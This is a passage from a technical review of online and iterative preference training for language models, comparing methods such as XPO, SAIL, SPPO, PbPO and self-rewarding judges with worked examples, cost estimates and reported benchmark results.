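Xie and colleagues describe this as optimism in the face of uncertainty. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of a response equals its true reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the best value of the RLHF objective for that prompt. If the true reward of a familiar response is held fixed, lowering its implicit reward means assuming a higher best value. The policy therefore behaves as if better responses exist among those it has not tried, and the new labels correct this assumption if it is wrong.

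XPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$. $C$ measures how well the best possible sampler could cover all the policies under consideration, so it does not depend on whether the reference policy is a good sampler. In the two-response case, $C$ is at most 2. The guarantee assumes that XPO exactly minimizes a generally non-convex loss in every round, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data.

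XPO's bonus lowers the probability of familiar responses even if their comparisons are easy to predict, while SAIL's sampling term favours responses whose comparisons the policy already predicts well.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also calls its optimistic method, SELM, "bilevel". The outer level fits a reward to comparisons already collected, with a bonus for rewards under which some policy could score highly. The inner level finds that policy. As in SAIL, the inner problem has an exact solution, so training needs no separate reward model. But SELM's inner policy enters the objective through the optimism bonus, while SAIL's generates the comparisons on which the outer level is evaluated, so the shared term does not make SELM a case of SAIL's problem. The SELM paper reports consistent improvements on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench.

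Exploration theory is useful for deciding how to sample, but both XPO's proof and its loss assume Bradley–Terry preferences. In the three-answer cycle, no reward can represent the preferences, so more informative data would not help a reward model fit them.

### Short steps from the latest policy

He and colleagues describe iterative preference training as a proximal point method, a standard optimisation technique that limits how far each step can move. Round $t$ solves

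$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_t(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The choice of loss, such as DPO, IPO, SPPO or REBEL, determines how the algorithm estimates $r_t$. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) compares REBEL's guarantees to those of natural policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's behaviour.

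SPPO has a similar link to reinforcement learning. Wu, Sun and colleagues interpret its squared loss as a "semi-online" policy gradient, because SPPO collects responses at the start of each round rather than before every update. The proximal view therefore connects preference losses to policy-gradient methods more broadly than the IPO result does, although most of these connections are approximate.

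In the two-answer example, refreshing the reference policy raises the limit of training from 80% to 100%. The table compares this with other update rules, assuming exact updates, $\beta = 1$ and an initial policy that gives each answer a probability of 50%. For SPPO, $\eta = 1$. In the row with two references, both KL penalties have a weight of 1, as in the double penalty of Nash Prox, but the reward is the Bradley–Terry reward.

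| Method | A after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| DPO, latest policy as reference | 80% | 94% | 98.5% | 100% |
| The same with momentum of 0.5 | 80% | 97% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Fixed and latest references together | 67% | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| SPPO | 57% | 65% | 71% | 100% |

Keeping the fixed reference alongside the latest one gives smaller steps and still leads to the original target.

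The row with momentum is He and colleagues' accelerated method. After each round, it moves the policy further in the direction of its latest change before collecting new data. Their theorem predicts a smaller optimisation error but a larger statistical error, because label noise also accumulates faster. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, two accelerated rounds achieved about the same win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 as three ordinary rounds of iterative DPO (37.5% and 37.7%, respectively), with shorter responses.

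The proximal view explains how a policy changes given a reward estimate, but not whether that estimate remains reliable far from the original data. As the policy approaches 100%, small reward errors can have large effects.

### Proposals that call themselves unified

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe their proposals as "unified", with different meanings. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, uses the word for combining two kinds of exploration. The method, PbPO, works in two steps:

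1. An extra "enhancer" policy writes responses chosen to differ from the previous policy's in ways that past comparisons have not covered. A labeller compares responses from these two policies.
2. The main policy trains against the least favourable reward model that still explains the collected labels almost as well as the best one.

The second step solves

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{k-1}}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

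where $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the set of plausible rewards. A policy can score well here only if it improves on its predecessor under all of them. Jia calls this step "reward-aware exploration", but it is cautious where XPO is optimistic. Most of the deliberate search comes from the enhancer policy.

The practical version of PbPO is also a two-level problem, but it reverses SAIL's levels. It chooses the policy at the upper level and the reward, given that policy, at the lower level. PbPO's objective has no KL penalty, so it does not reduce to DPO.

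For rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, Jia proves a regret bound proportional to $\kappa d\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order $d\sqrt{K}$, so the bound is close to the best possible if $\kappa$ is small. But $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the largest reward gap, from about 6 for a gap of $\ln 4$ to about 150 for a gap of 5.

In Jia's experiments with LLaMA2-7B, PbPO averaged 57.6% accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, compared with 50.8% for online DPO. Removing either step made results worse. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, even though the paper's title includes the word "bootstrapping".

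Other proposals unify the losses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents the ΨPO objective, which averages a function $\Psi$ of the implicit-reward gap over a dataset. Choosing $\Psi(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ gives DPO, and other functions give other preference losses. Since the dataset is an input, the formula applies equally to old and new responses and cannot be used to explain why one would work better than the other.

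*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) compares gradients instead. It extends an earlier framework, HPT, which writes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as policy gradients with different advantages. An advantage is the number that sets how strongly an update pushes a response's probability up or down. It is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning, while for DPO it is $\beta$ times the usual sigmoid weight, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. This describes a single update precisely but does not determine where repeated updates lead.

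*Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a still broader common objective, maximising the probability of "preference samples", which may be single expert demonstrations or ranked lists. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both fit this objective, but nearly all the differences between them lie in how a sample and its probability are defined.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025), another self-described unified framework, discusses hybrids of offline and online training. One of them, HyPO, learns preferences from offline data and uses new responses only for KL regularisation. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) adds a value term to a DPO-type loss in both offline and online training.

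Methods that share a formula can also have different solutions. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods have the same optimum only under a certain condition. When that condition fails, some other policy has a lower DPO loss than the policy that is optimal for RLHF. A framework that treats DPO and RLHF as interchangeable is then wrong about which policy training ends with.

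### Which formulation passes the tests?

The table applies the three tests of a useful unification: whether it recovers existing methods, identifies the policy they converge to, and predicts which method will work better. Percentages are for the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$ and an even initial reference policy.

| Formulation | Methods recovered | Intended probability of A | Practical prediction |
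|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL's two-level problem | DPO, if the data is fixed | 72% | Accounting for the policy's effect on its data improves alignment |
| Game | Online IPO; SPPO and DNO in theory | 57%, or 100% without a KL penalty | Reward-based methods fail on cyclic preferences |
| Exploration (XPO) | Nearly online DPO, if $\alpha = 0$ | 80% | A bonus saves labels when the reference rarely writes good responses |
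| Short steps | Iterative DPO with a moving reference, SPPO, IPO, REBEL | 100% | More rounds act like a smaller $\beta$; momentum saves rounds |
| PbPO | None exactly | 100% | Targeted sampling and cautious updates both help |
| ΨPO | DPO and other offline losses | Depends on $\Psi$ and the data | None about sampling |

The proximal view does best on the first test, and its prediction about momentum agrees with an experiment on a language model. Exploration theory is the most specific about when to change the sampler. The game view leads to the most precise prediction about failure, and the synthetic experiment supports that prediction, but nobody has shown that cycles matter much for the language models in these studies.

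Ding and colleagues' claim that their two-level problem covers all existing approaches is false as stated. Nash learning already existed when they made the claim, and the three-answer cycle shows that it can't be reduced to a single Bradley–Terry reward. The two-level problem also doesn't cover iterative DPO with a moving reference. SAIL's lower level has a fixed reference, so it could describe each round separately but not the sequence of rounds that takes the policy to 100%.

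Even on-policy DPO with a fixed reference fits SAIL's formulation only without the sampling term in SAIL's gradient, and removing that term moves the stopping point from 72% to 80%. SAIL therefore shares a reward-learning loss and a KL-regularised policy problem with many of these methods, but its combined objective defines a new method rather than describing the old ones.

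## How fresh the responses must be, and what generating them costs

Every online method needs new responses, and generating them can take longer than training on them. Most experiments find that using new responses improves the policy, but many also change the labeller or the amount of data along with the sampler, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from fresh responses.

### Online AI feedback

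*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested online preference training in which a large language model labels two new responses from the current policy at each update. The labelling model scores each pair in both orders, and the method averages the scores to cancel any position bias. The gradient treats the responses and labels as fixed, so it has no counterpart to SAIL's sampling term.

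The policy was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, and the labeller was a large one. Human raters compared the online policies with policies trained offline on existing human preferences. SLiC, the third loss in the table, stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough.

| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
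| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

On the summaries, the offline DPO policy began to deteriorate sharply after about 3,500 updates, while the online policy kept improving. The labeller was also easy to redirect. When it was told to favour shorter responses, the average length of the policy's responses fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and they were still better than the fine-tuned model's.

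These differences are large, but the online and offline runs had different labellers as well as different samplers. A strong language model judged the new responses, while people had judged the old ones. The form of the labels can matter too. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI labeller's numerical scores agree with people more often than its pairwise choices do, and that training on the scores outperforms Guo and colleagues' method.

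### Five explanations for the online advantage

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave online and offline training the same information about preferences. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model stood in for people and relabelled four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online runs, Tang and colleagues first trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge the policy's new responses. Both the online and offline policies trained with the IPO loss.

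They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, because both methods over-optimise if they move too far from it. They did not equalise computing time. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed baseline, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. This happened even though Tang and colleagues tuned the settings only for the offline runs. They then tested five possible explanations:

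1. **Online data covers more responses.** They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained another policy on them in random order. It did little better than ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of general chats, where it came much closer to the online policy.
2. **The offline responses are too poor.** They trained offline on pairs that the final online policy had written. These were much better responses, but the resulting policy improved only slightly on the fine-tuned model.
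3. **Offline policies are worse at ranking responses.** The separate preference models did rank pairs more accurately than the policies. But offline policies with higher accuracy did not write better responses, and the online policies wrote better ones despite ranking the dataset's pairs no better than chance.
4. **Contrastive losses cause the gap.** They replaced IPO with a loss that simply imitates the better response in each pair. The gap remained except on general chats.
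5. **Larger policies would close the gap.** It narrowed slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, but did not disappear.

The evidence against coverage is weaker than this list suggests. Training on shuffled online data matched online training when the policy imitated the better responses. With IPO, the gap between the two narrowed for larger policies on two of the three tasks with clear results. Current models are much larger than any of these policies, so coverage may explain more of their behaviour.

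The shuffling result is still puzzling because the order of the pairs does not change the minimum of the loss. The order must matter because real training takes a limited number of steps and never reaches that minimum. Online training always uses responses that the policy is currently likely to write. Offline training can reduce its loss by making both responses in an old pair less likely, without making the policy write better ones. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the probability of the dataset's winning responses fell most under offline training.

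Changing the dataset gave a similar result. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the fine-tuned model, the policy's starting point. The responses didn't have to be exactly fresh, since mild shuffling of the online data did no harm and performance fell only when the shuffling became more extensive.

Tang and colleagues also found that none of their policies ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. This is a bad sign for methods in which the policy labels its own responses.

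### How one round improves the next

Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason why coverage matters. Their theory tracks how the sampler's coverage changes as the policy trains, whereas earlier theories treated it as fixed.

In the two-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives A only 1%, the labeller prefers A 80% of the time, and $\beta = 0.23$, so the target policy also gives A 80%. Only about 20 of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy contain both answers. If A wins 15 of those 20, DPO raises the policy's probability of A to 54%. About 500 of the next 1,000 pairs, sampled from this updated policy, contain both answers, which is enough to estimate the labeller's preference to within about two percentage points. An offline learner would need around 25,000 pairs from the reference policy to get as many informative ones.

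The first estimate was wrong, since A won only 75% of the informative pairs, but it still made the next batch much more useful. An error in the other direction also helps. If A wins 17 of the 20, the policy moves to 95% and the next 1,000 pairs include about 100 informative ones.

For the general result, Kim and colleagues use log-linear policies and measure coverage by how much the features of responses vary. Let $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features under policy $\pi$. The coverage of the target $\pi^*$ is the smallest $C$ for which

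$$\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi).$$

This means the features of the target's responses have at most $C$ times the variance of the sampler's in every direction. A smaller $C$ is better. In the example, $C$ falls from 16 for the reference policy to 0.64 after the first round.

Now let $r_k$ bound the distance between the parameters of the policy in round $k$ and those of the target, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. With $n$ labelled pairs per round, the analysis gives a bound of the form

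$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\, C(r_k),$$

where $A$ collects constants and logarithmic factors. As the policy gets closer to the target, $C(r_k)$ falls, so the same number of pairs gives a smaller error in the next round. Take the crude bound $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3, and $A/n = 0.005$. The bound on the distance falls from 3 to 1.42, then 0.29, then 0.09. An offline learner that sampled only from the initial policy would need about 225 batches to obtain the bound that the online learner reaches with three. Further rounds help little, because the noise in a batch of that size keeps the bound above about 0.08.

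### The gap in sample complexity

Let $R$ be the initial bound on the distance and $C$ the corresponding worst coverage. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, Kim and colleagues prove that offline learning needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

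apart from logarithmic factors. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the whole cost of precision in the offline case, but only a logarithm in the on-policy case. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give a million pairs offline and about 39,000 on-policy.

These figures omit large constants. The proof of the on-policy bound includes a factor of $52e^{4\beta R}$, or about 2,800 when $\beta R = 1$. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how data requirements scale than for choosing a batch size. Both methods also need roughly $C$ pairs before they learn much. If the reference policy almost never generates a good response, $C$ can be enormous, and an exploration bonus may still be worthwhile.

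The result requires several assumptions besides Bradley–Terry labels and log-linear policies. The policy class must contain the target, the target's responses must vary in every feature direction, and coverage must worsen fairly regularly with distance from the target. Training must find the exact minimum of the loss in every round. For the comparison above, $\beta$ must also be about $1/R$, which amounts to assuming that the true rewards are bounded.

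Tang and colleagues' experiment conflicts with the assumption that every learner minimises its loss exactly. Under that assumption, a policy trained on the shuffled data from all the online rounds should do about as well as the online policy, but in most of their IPO runs it did worse. Kim and colleagues' theory explains why online training collects more informative pairs, but not why the order of those pairs matters.

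The analysis also implies that a run benefits from large batches early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when it needs precision. Smaller batches can be enough in between. The paper also proposes a sampler that draws half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all feature directions. In theory, this sampler needs only two rounds and does not depend on the initial coverage. But constructing the fixed distribution means optimising over the possible responses to every prompt, which is a serious obstacle for text.

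### Testing the coverage theory

In a summarization test, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on-policy for five rounds. In each round, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled two new responses per prompt. The offline run instead made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Both runs therefore had the same initial sampler, labeller and number of training passes, so the comparison is cleaner than Guo and colleagues'. Averaged over five repetitions, the on-policy win rate kept rising, while the offline policy stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

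The on-policy run also saw five times as many distinct pairs, so some of the offline policy's trouble may have come from repeating the same data. An offline run with five different batches from the initial policy would separate the effect of repetition from that of stale responses.

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The model started at 32.0%. Preference distillation resembles DPO but trains on the reward model's preference probabilities instead of a single winner.

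| Loss | Off-policy, final | On-policy, round 1 | On-policy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 3 rounds or passes | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation, 3 rounds or passes | 36.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| REBEL, 5 rounds or passes | 33.9% | 40.8% | 42.9% |

The benefit of on-policy data depended heavily on the loss, ranging from about four percentage points for DPO to nine for REBEL. With DPO, one on-policy round was not enough to beat three passes over fixed data. REBEL peaked at 43.8% in its third round and then declined slightly. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because REBEL moves the reference policy every round, and their corrected version reached 44.1% in the fifth round. These differences in REBEL's scores are too small to show whether their explanation is right.

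### When other models' responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*, found that several weaker models learned more from other models' responses than from their own. They trained each model for two rounds with DPO and tried every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and a single preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs.

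The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent. "Off" and "on" mean off-policy and on-policy data. Where two words appear, they give the data used in the first and second rounds.

| Model | Start | Off | On | Off, off | Off, on | On, off | On, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (fine-tuned) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
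| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On-policy data was always better for Llama-3, which had already been through extensive instruction training. Zephyr did best with a round of off-policy data followed by a round of its own responses. Off-policy data was better for Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia at every stage, but most of those differences are below two percentage points, so they are weaker evidence than the Zephyr results.

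Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing learning into two stages. A model that rarely writes good responses first needs diverse examples to learn what the labeller likes. Once it can write good responses, it benefits more from high-quality examples, including its own.

They tested this by training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less diverse. In the first round, the UltraFeedback data raised Zephyr's win rate by 12.7 points and the Llama-3 data by only 5.4, about the same as Zephyr's own responses. After a round on UltraFeedback, more UltraFeedback data added only 3.0 points, while Llama-3's responses added 8.6 and Zephyr's own added 12.5. Quality alone cannot explain why the Llama-3 data helped less than UltraFeedback in the first round. The need for quality also doesn't explain why Zephyr's own responses helped most in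 the second, although training on them gave a raw win rate no better than training on Llama-3's.

Sun and colleagues also offer a simple rule for choosing the data. The preference model compares the policy's responses with those in the dataset, and developers use whichever wins more often. This rule picked the better data in 14 of the 15 DPO comparisons in the table. It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when the policy's responses won 58% of the time but the UltraFeedback data improved the model more.

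These results fit the coverage theory better than the paper's title might suggest, because the theory gives on-policy data no special status and another model's responses can cover the target better than a weak policy's own. They also qualify Guo and colleagues' finding that online training beats offline, which is a safer expectation for a capable starting model than for a weak one. Switching between off-policy and on-policy data also has risks. With SLiC instead of DPO, Llama-3's win rate collapsed to 12.7% after an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one.

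### What one update costs

The sample counts above measure labelled pairs, not computing time. If people provide the labels, needing fewer pairs may save far more money than it costs to generate the responses. Computing time matters more if a reward model provides the labels.

The table gives a rough count of the arithmetic, in units of one forward pass of the policy over one response. A training step takes about three units per response, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. DPO also needs a forward pass through the reference policy. The table assumes that the policy, the reference policy and the reward model are the same size, and ignores the prompts.

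| Work for one preference pair | Offline DPO | Online, two responses | Online, best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the policy | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Run the reference policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Generate responses | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Score them with a reward model | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **8** | **12** | **24** |

Offline training can use even less compute, because developers can store the reference policy's probabilities and reuse them on every pass. The total also depends on the labeller. Labelling with the policy's implicit reward adds almost no compute, because the DPO loss already needs the same probabilities. A language model that judges each pair in both orders processes four responses per pair, and it may be much larger than the policy. At Guo and colleagues' batch size of 128 pairs, 12,000 updates require generating about three million responses and running such a labeller about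 three million times.

The table underestimates how long generation takes. Training processes all the tokens of a response at once, but generation has to finish each token before starting the next. A 500-token response therefore takes 500 consecutive passes through the model, and each pass uses the processor inefficiently unless it handles many responses together.

### SAIL's extra training time

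Ding and colleagues measured how much longer three variants of SAIL took than offline DPO. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the reward models used for scoring had 7 billion. The last column shows the measured overhead divided by the share of new data, which is a rough linear estimate of the overhead when all the training data is new.

| Variant | Share of data affected | Measured extra time | Rough estimate at 100% |
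|---|---|---|---|
| Policy relabels existing pairs | 40% | 12% | Not applicable |
| Policy generates and labels pairs | 30% | 86% | 290% |
| Policy generates pairs, reward model labels them | 30% | 189% | 630% |

Fully online training would take about four times as long as DPO when the policy labels its own responses, and about seven times as long when the reward model labels them. Both figures are estimates, not measurements, and assume that training time rises in proportion to the amount of new data. They may be too high because generating larger batches is more efficient.

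The arithmetic count predicts that generating 30% of the pairs would add only about 8% to training time, about a tenth of the measured 86%. It is much more accurate for scoring, which processes whole responses at once. A 7-billion-parameter reward model is 14 times the size of the policy, so the count predicts that scoring 30% of the pairs would add about 105% to training time. The measured difference between the last two variants is 103 percentage points. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the count ignores prompts and the savings from updating only a small set of added weights, as Ding and colleagues did.

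The relative overhead of scoring should fall for larger policies. By the same count, scoring 30% of the pairs adds 7% with an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Ding and colleagues do not break down the overhead for their larger models, but they report 2 to 12 hours per run on four A100 processors for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

SAIL's abstract describes its overhead as minimal compared with iterative methods. That fits relabelling, but not the variants with an overhead of 86% or 189% over DPO. SAIL limits new data to 30%, partly to stay within a time budget, so its win rates come from training on mostly old data. The paper also leaves iterative DPO and PPO out of its main comparisons because of the computation they require.

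### Using older responses to save time

Online training can run faster if it uses slightly older responses. In synchronous training, the policy generates a batch of responses, trains on it, and then generates another. In *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) use one set of processors to generate responses while another trains on the previous batch, so neither has to wait for the other.

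If generation takes time $g$ and training takes time $t$, a synchronous system with separate processors needs $g + t$ per batch, while an asynchronous one needs only the larger of the two. This saves at most half the time, when $g = t$. If generation takes 2.9 times as long as training, as in the rough SAIL estimate, the saving is about 26%. Moving some processors from training to generation would balance the work better. The drawback of asynchronous training is that each batch comes from an earlier version of the policy.

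Lanchantin and colleagues found that semi-online DPO, which makes several updates between sampler refreshes, performed about as well as fully online DPO, and that both did much better than offline DPO. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that mild shuffling is harmless. Refreshing less often saves time because the system copies new weights to the sampler less often and the sampler can generate large batches at once. It does not by itself reduce the number of responses.

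Older responses are harder to use with some losses than with others. The DPO loss does not depend on which model generated the responses, so it needs no correction for their age. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO estimate an average over the current policy's responses. To use older ones, they weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it.

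Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, show how these weights make training unstable. As the policy changes, a few responses get very large weights and dominate the update. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the batch is worth only about four equally weighted responses. Across tasks in mathematics, reasoning and tool use, Huang and colleagues found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisier updates.

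Their remedy lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and subtracts a baseline chosen to minimise the remaining noise. With it, training stayed stable on responses up to 128 steps old. *DORA* (2026), which presents an asynchronous training system, and *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) also address this problem at scale. How old a response can be therefore depends on the loss and on how fast the policy changes, so a limit that works for GRPO may not work for DPO.

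## How a model labels its own responses

Preference training needs labelled responses, and using a human or large model to label new ones can cost more than generating them. In self-labelling, the policy labels its own responses. Developers can prompt the policy to grade them or derive labels from the probabilities it assigns to them. With either method, updating the policy also changes the labeller.

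Most of these methods still use some information from outside the policy. The amount varies more than names like "self-rewarding" suggest.

### The policy as a prompted judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a single model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, both to answer questions and to grade answers. The grading prompt describes a five-point scale on which points add up:

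- one point for relevant information
- a second for covering a substantial part of the question
- a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way
- a fourth for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective
- a fifth for an expert answer tailored to the question, with nothing superfluous

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the score. The wording of this prompt matters a lot. With it, a model not trained to grade responses agreed with human rankings of response pairs in 65.1% of cases. Agreement was only 26.6% when the same model used another five-point prompt, which described the scores as alternative quality levels. A result so far below 50% suggests that the second prompt produced many ties.

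The human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with ranked responses. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 human-written answers to teach the model to follow instructions. They also needed examples of grading, but the collection contained rankings without scores or justifications. So they had the fine-tuned model write evaluations and kept those whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had. This gave 1,630 training examples.

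After supervised training on both sets, each round of self-labelling has five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) reads eight example prompts and writes new ones.
2. The current policy writes four responses to each new prompt.
3. The same policy grades each response three times, and the average score becomes the response's reward.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
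5. DPO trains the next policy on these pairs, starting from the current one.

The table follows the model through training. The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, without length correction.

| Stage | New training data | Win rate | Average response length | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 human answers | Not reported | Not reported | 65.1% |
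| Iteration 1 | The same answers and 1,630 evaluations | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Iteration 2 | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Iteration 3 | 6,942 self-labelled pairs | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The first of the three iterations is ordinary supervised training, so only two use self-labelling. Most of the judge's improvement came from the first iteration, in which training on evaluations filtered by human rankings raised its accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. The two self-labelled rounds added 3.0 points.

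The policy's win rate doubled over those two rounds, but its responses also became more than twice as long, which may explain part of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also found a growing advantage over the baseline when they compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third iterations.

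Yuan and colleagues also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 updates, Claude 2 compared the latest checkpoint's responses with the previous checkpoint's on 253 validation prompts. Claude 2 labelled none of the training pairs, but its comparisons influenced which version of the policy labelled the next round.

### Judging the judgements

Self-rewarding trains the policy to write better responses, and any improvement in its grading is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model to grade better. The same model takes on a third role as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgements of a response and picking the more accurate one.

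The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first trained it on Yuan and colleagues' evaluation data. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every response eleven times. The average grades determined the preference pairs used to train the policy to respond. To train the judge, the method selected the response with the most varied grades for each prompt, and the meta-judge compared pairs of judgements of that response.

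Showing the meta-judge each pair of judgements in both orders reduced its position bias, and weighting the wins by position reduced it further. For example, if the judgement shown first won 60% of all comparisons, a win from first position counted 0.4 and a win from second position counted 0.6. A Bradley–Terry fit then turned the weighted wins into a score for each judgement. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgements formed a pair for DPO, unless the highest-scoring one was too long.

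This takes a lot of computation. Eleven judgements form 55 pairs, so 5,000 prompts require up to 550,000 meta-judge comparisons per round, in addition to 385,000 ordinary judgements. A round yields at most 5,000 pairs of responses and 5,000 pairs of judgements.

The method also controls the length of the responses. The winner is the shortest response whose score is close enough to the top, so it isn't always the top-scoring one. The loser is the longest response whose score is close enough to the bottom. For example, if the best score is 4.8 and the worst is 3.8, then with the setting used in the fourth round, the winner is the shortest response with at least 4.4 points, and the loser is the longest with at most 4.2.

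The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.5% after the supervised stage to 39.4% after four rounds. Self-rewarding with the same kind of length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so about 10 of the 14 percentage points gained did not depend on the model judging its own judgements.

The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had labelled, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original model. The standard error at this sample size is almost four percentage points. In a second test, each model picked the best and worst of seven responses. Agreement with GPT-4 on these pairs rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, but the version without a meta-judge reached 64.4%.

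The second test may also help explain how such a weak judge can train a better policy. Training uses only pairs with large score differences, and the judge can be more reliable on those than on pairs in general.

Training the judge on its own preferences taught it to give high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish between good responses. The last two rounds of training used only pairs of responses.

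A frozen judge avoids this drift. In an experiment from *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote and solved integration problems, and the original version of the model judged the solutions. The trained model's score on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose to 43%, an 8% improvement over the base model, and then stopped rising. The paper suggests that the frozen judge caused the plateau, but the experiment did not compare it with a judge updated during training.

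### Judging one reasoning step at a time

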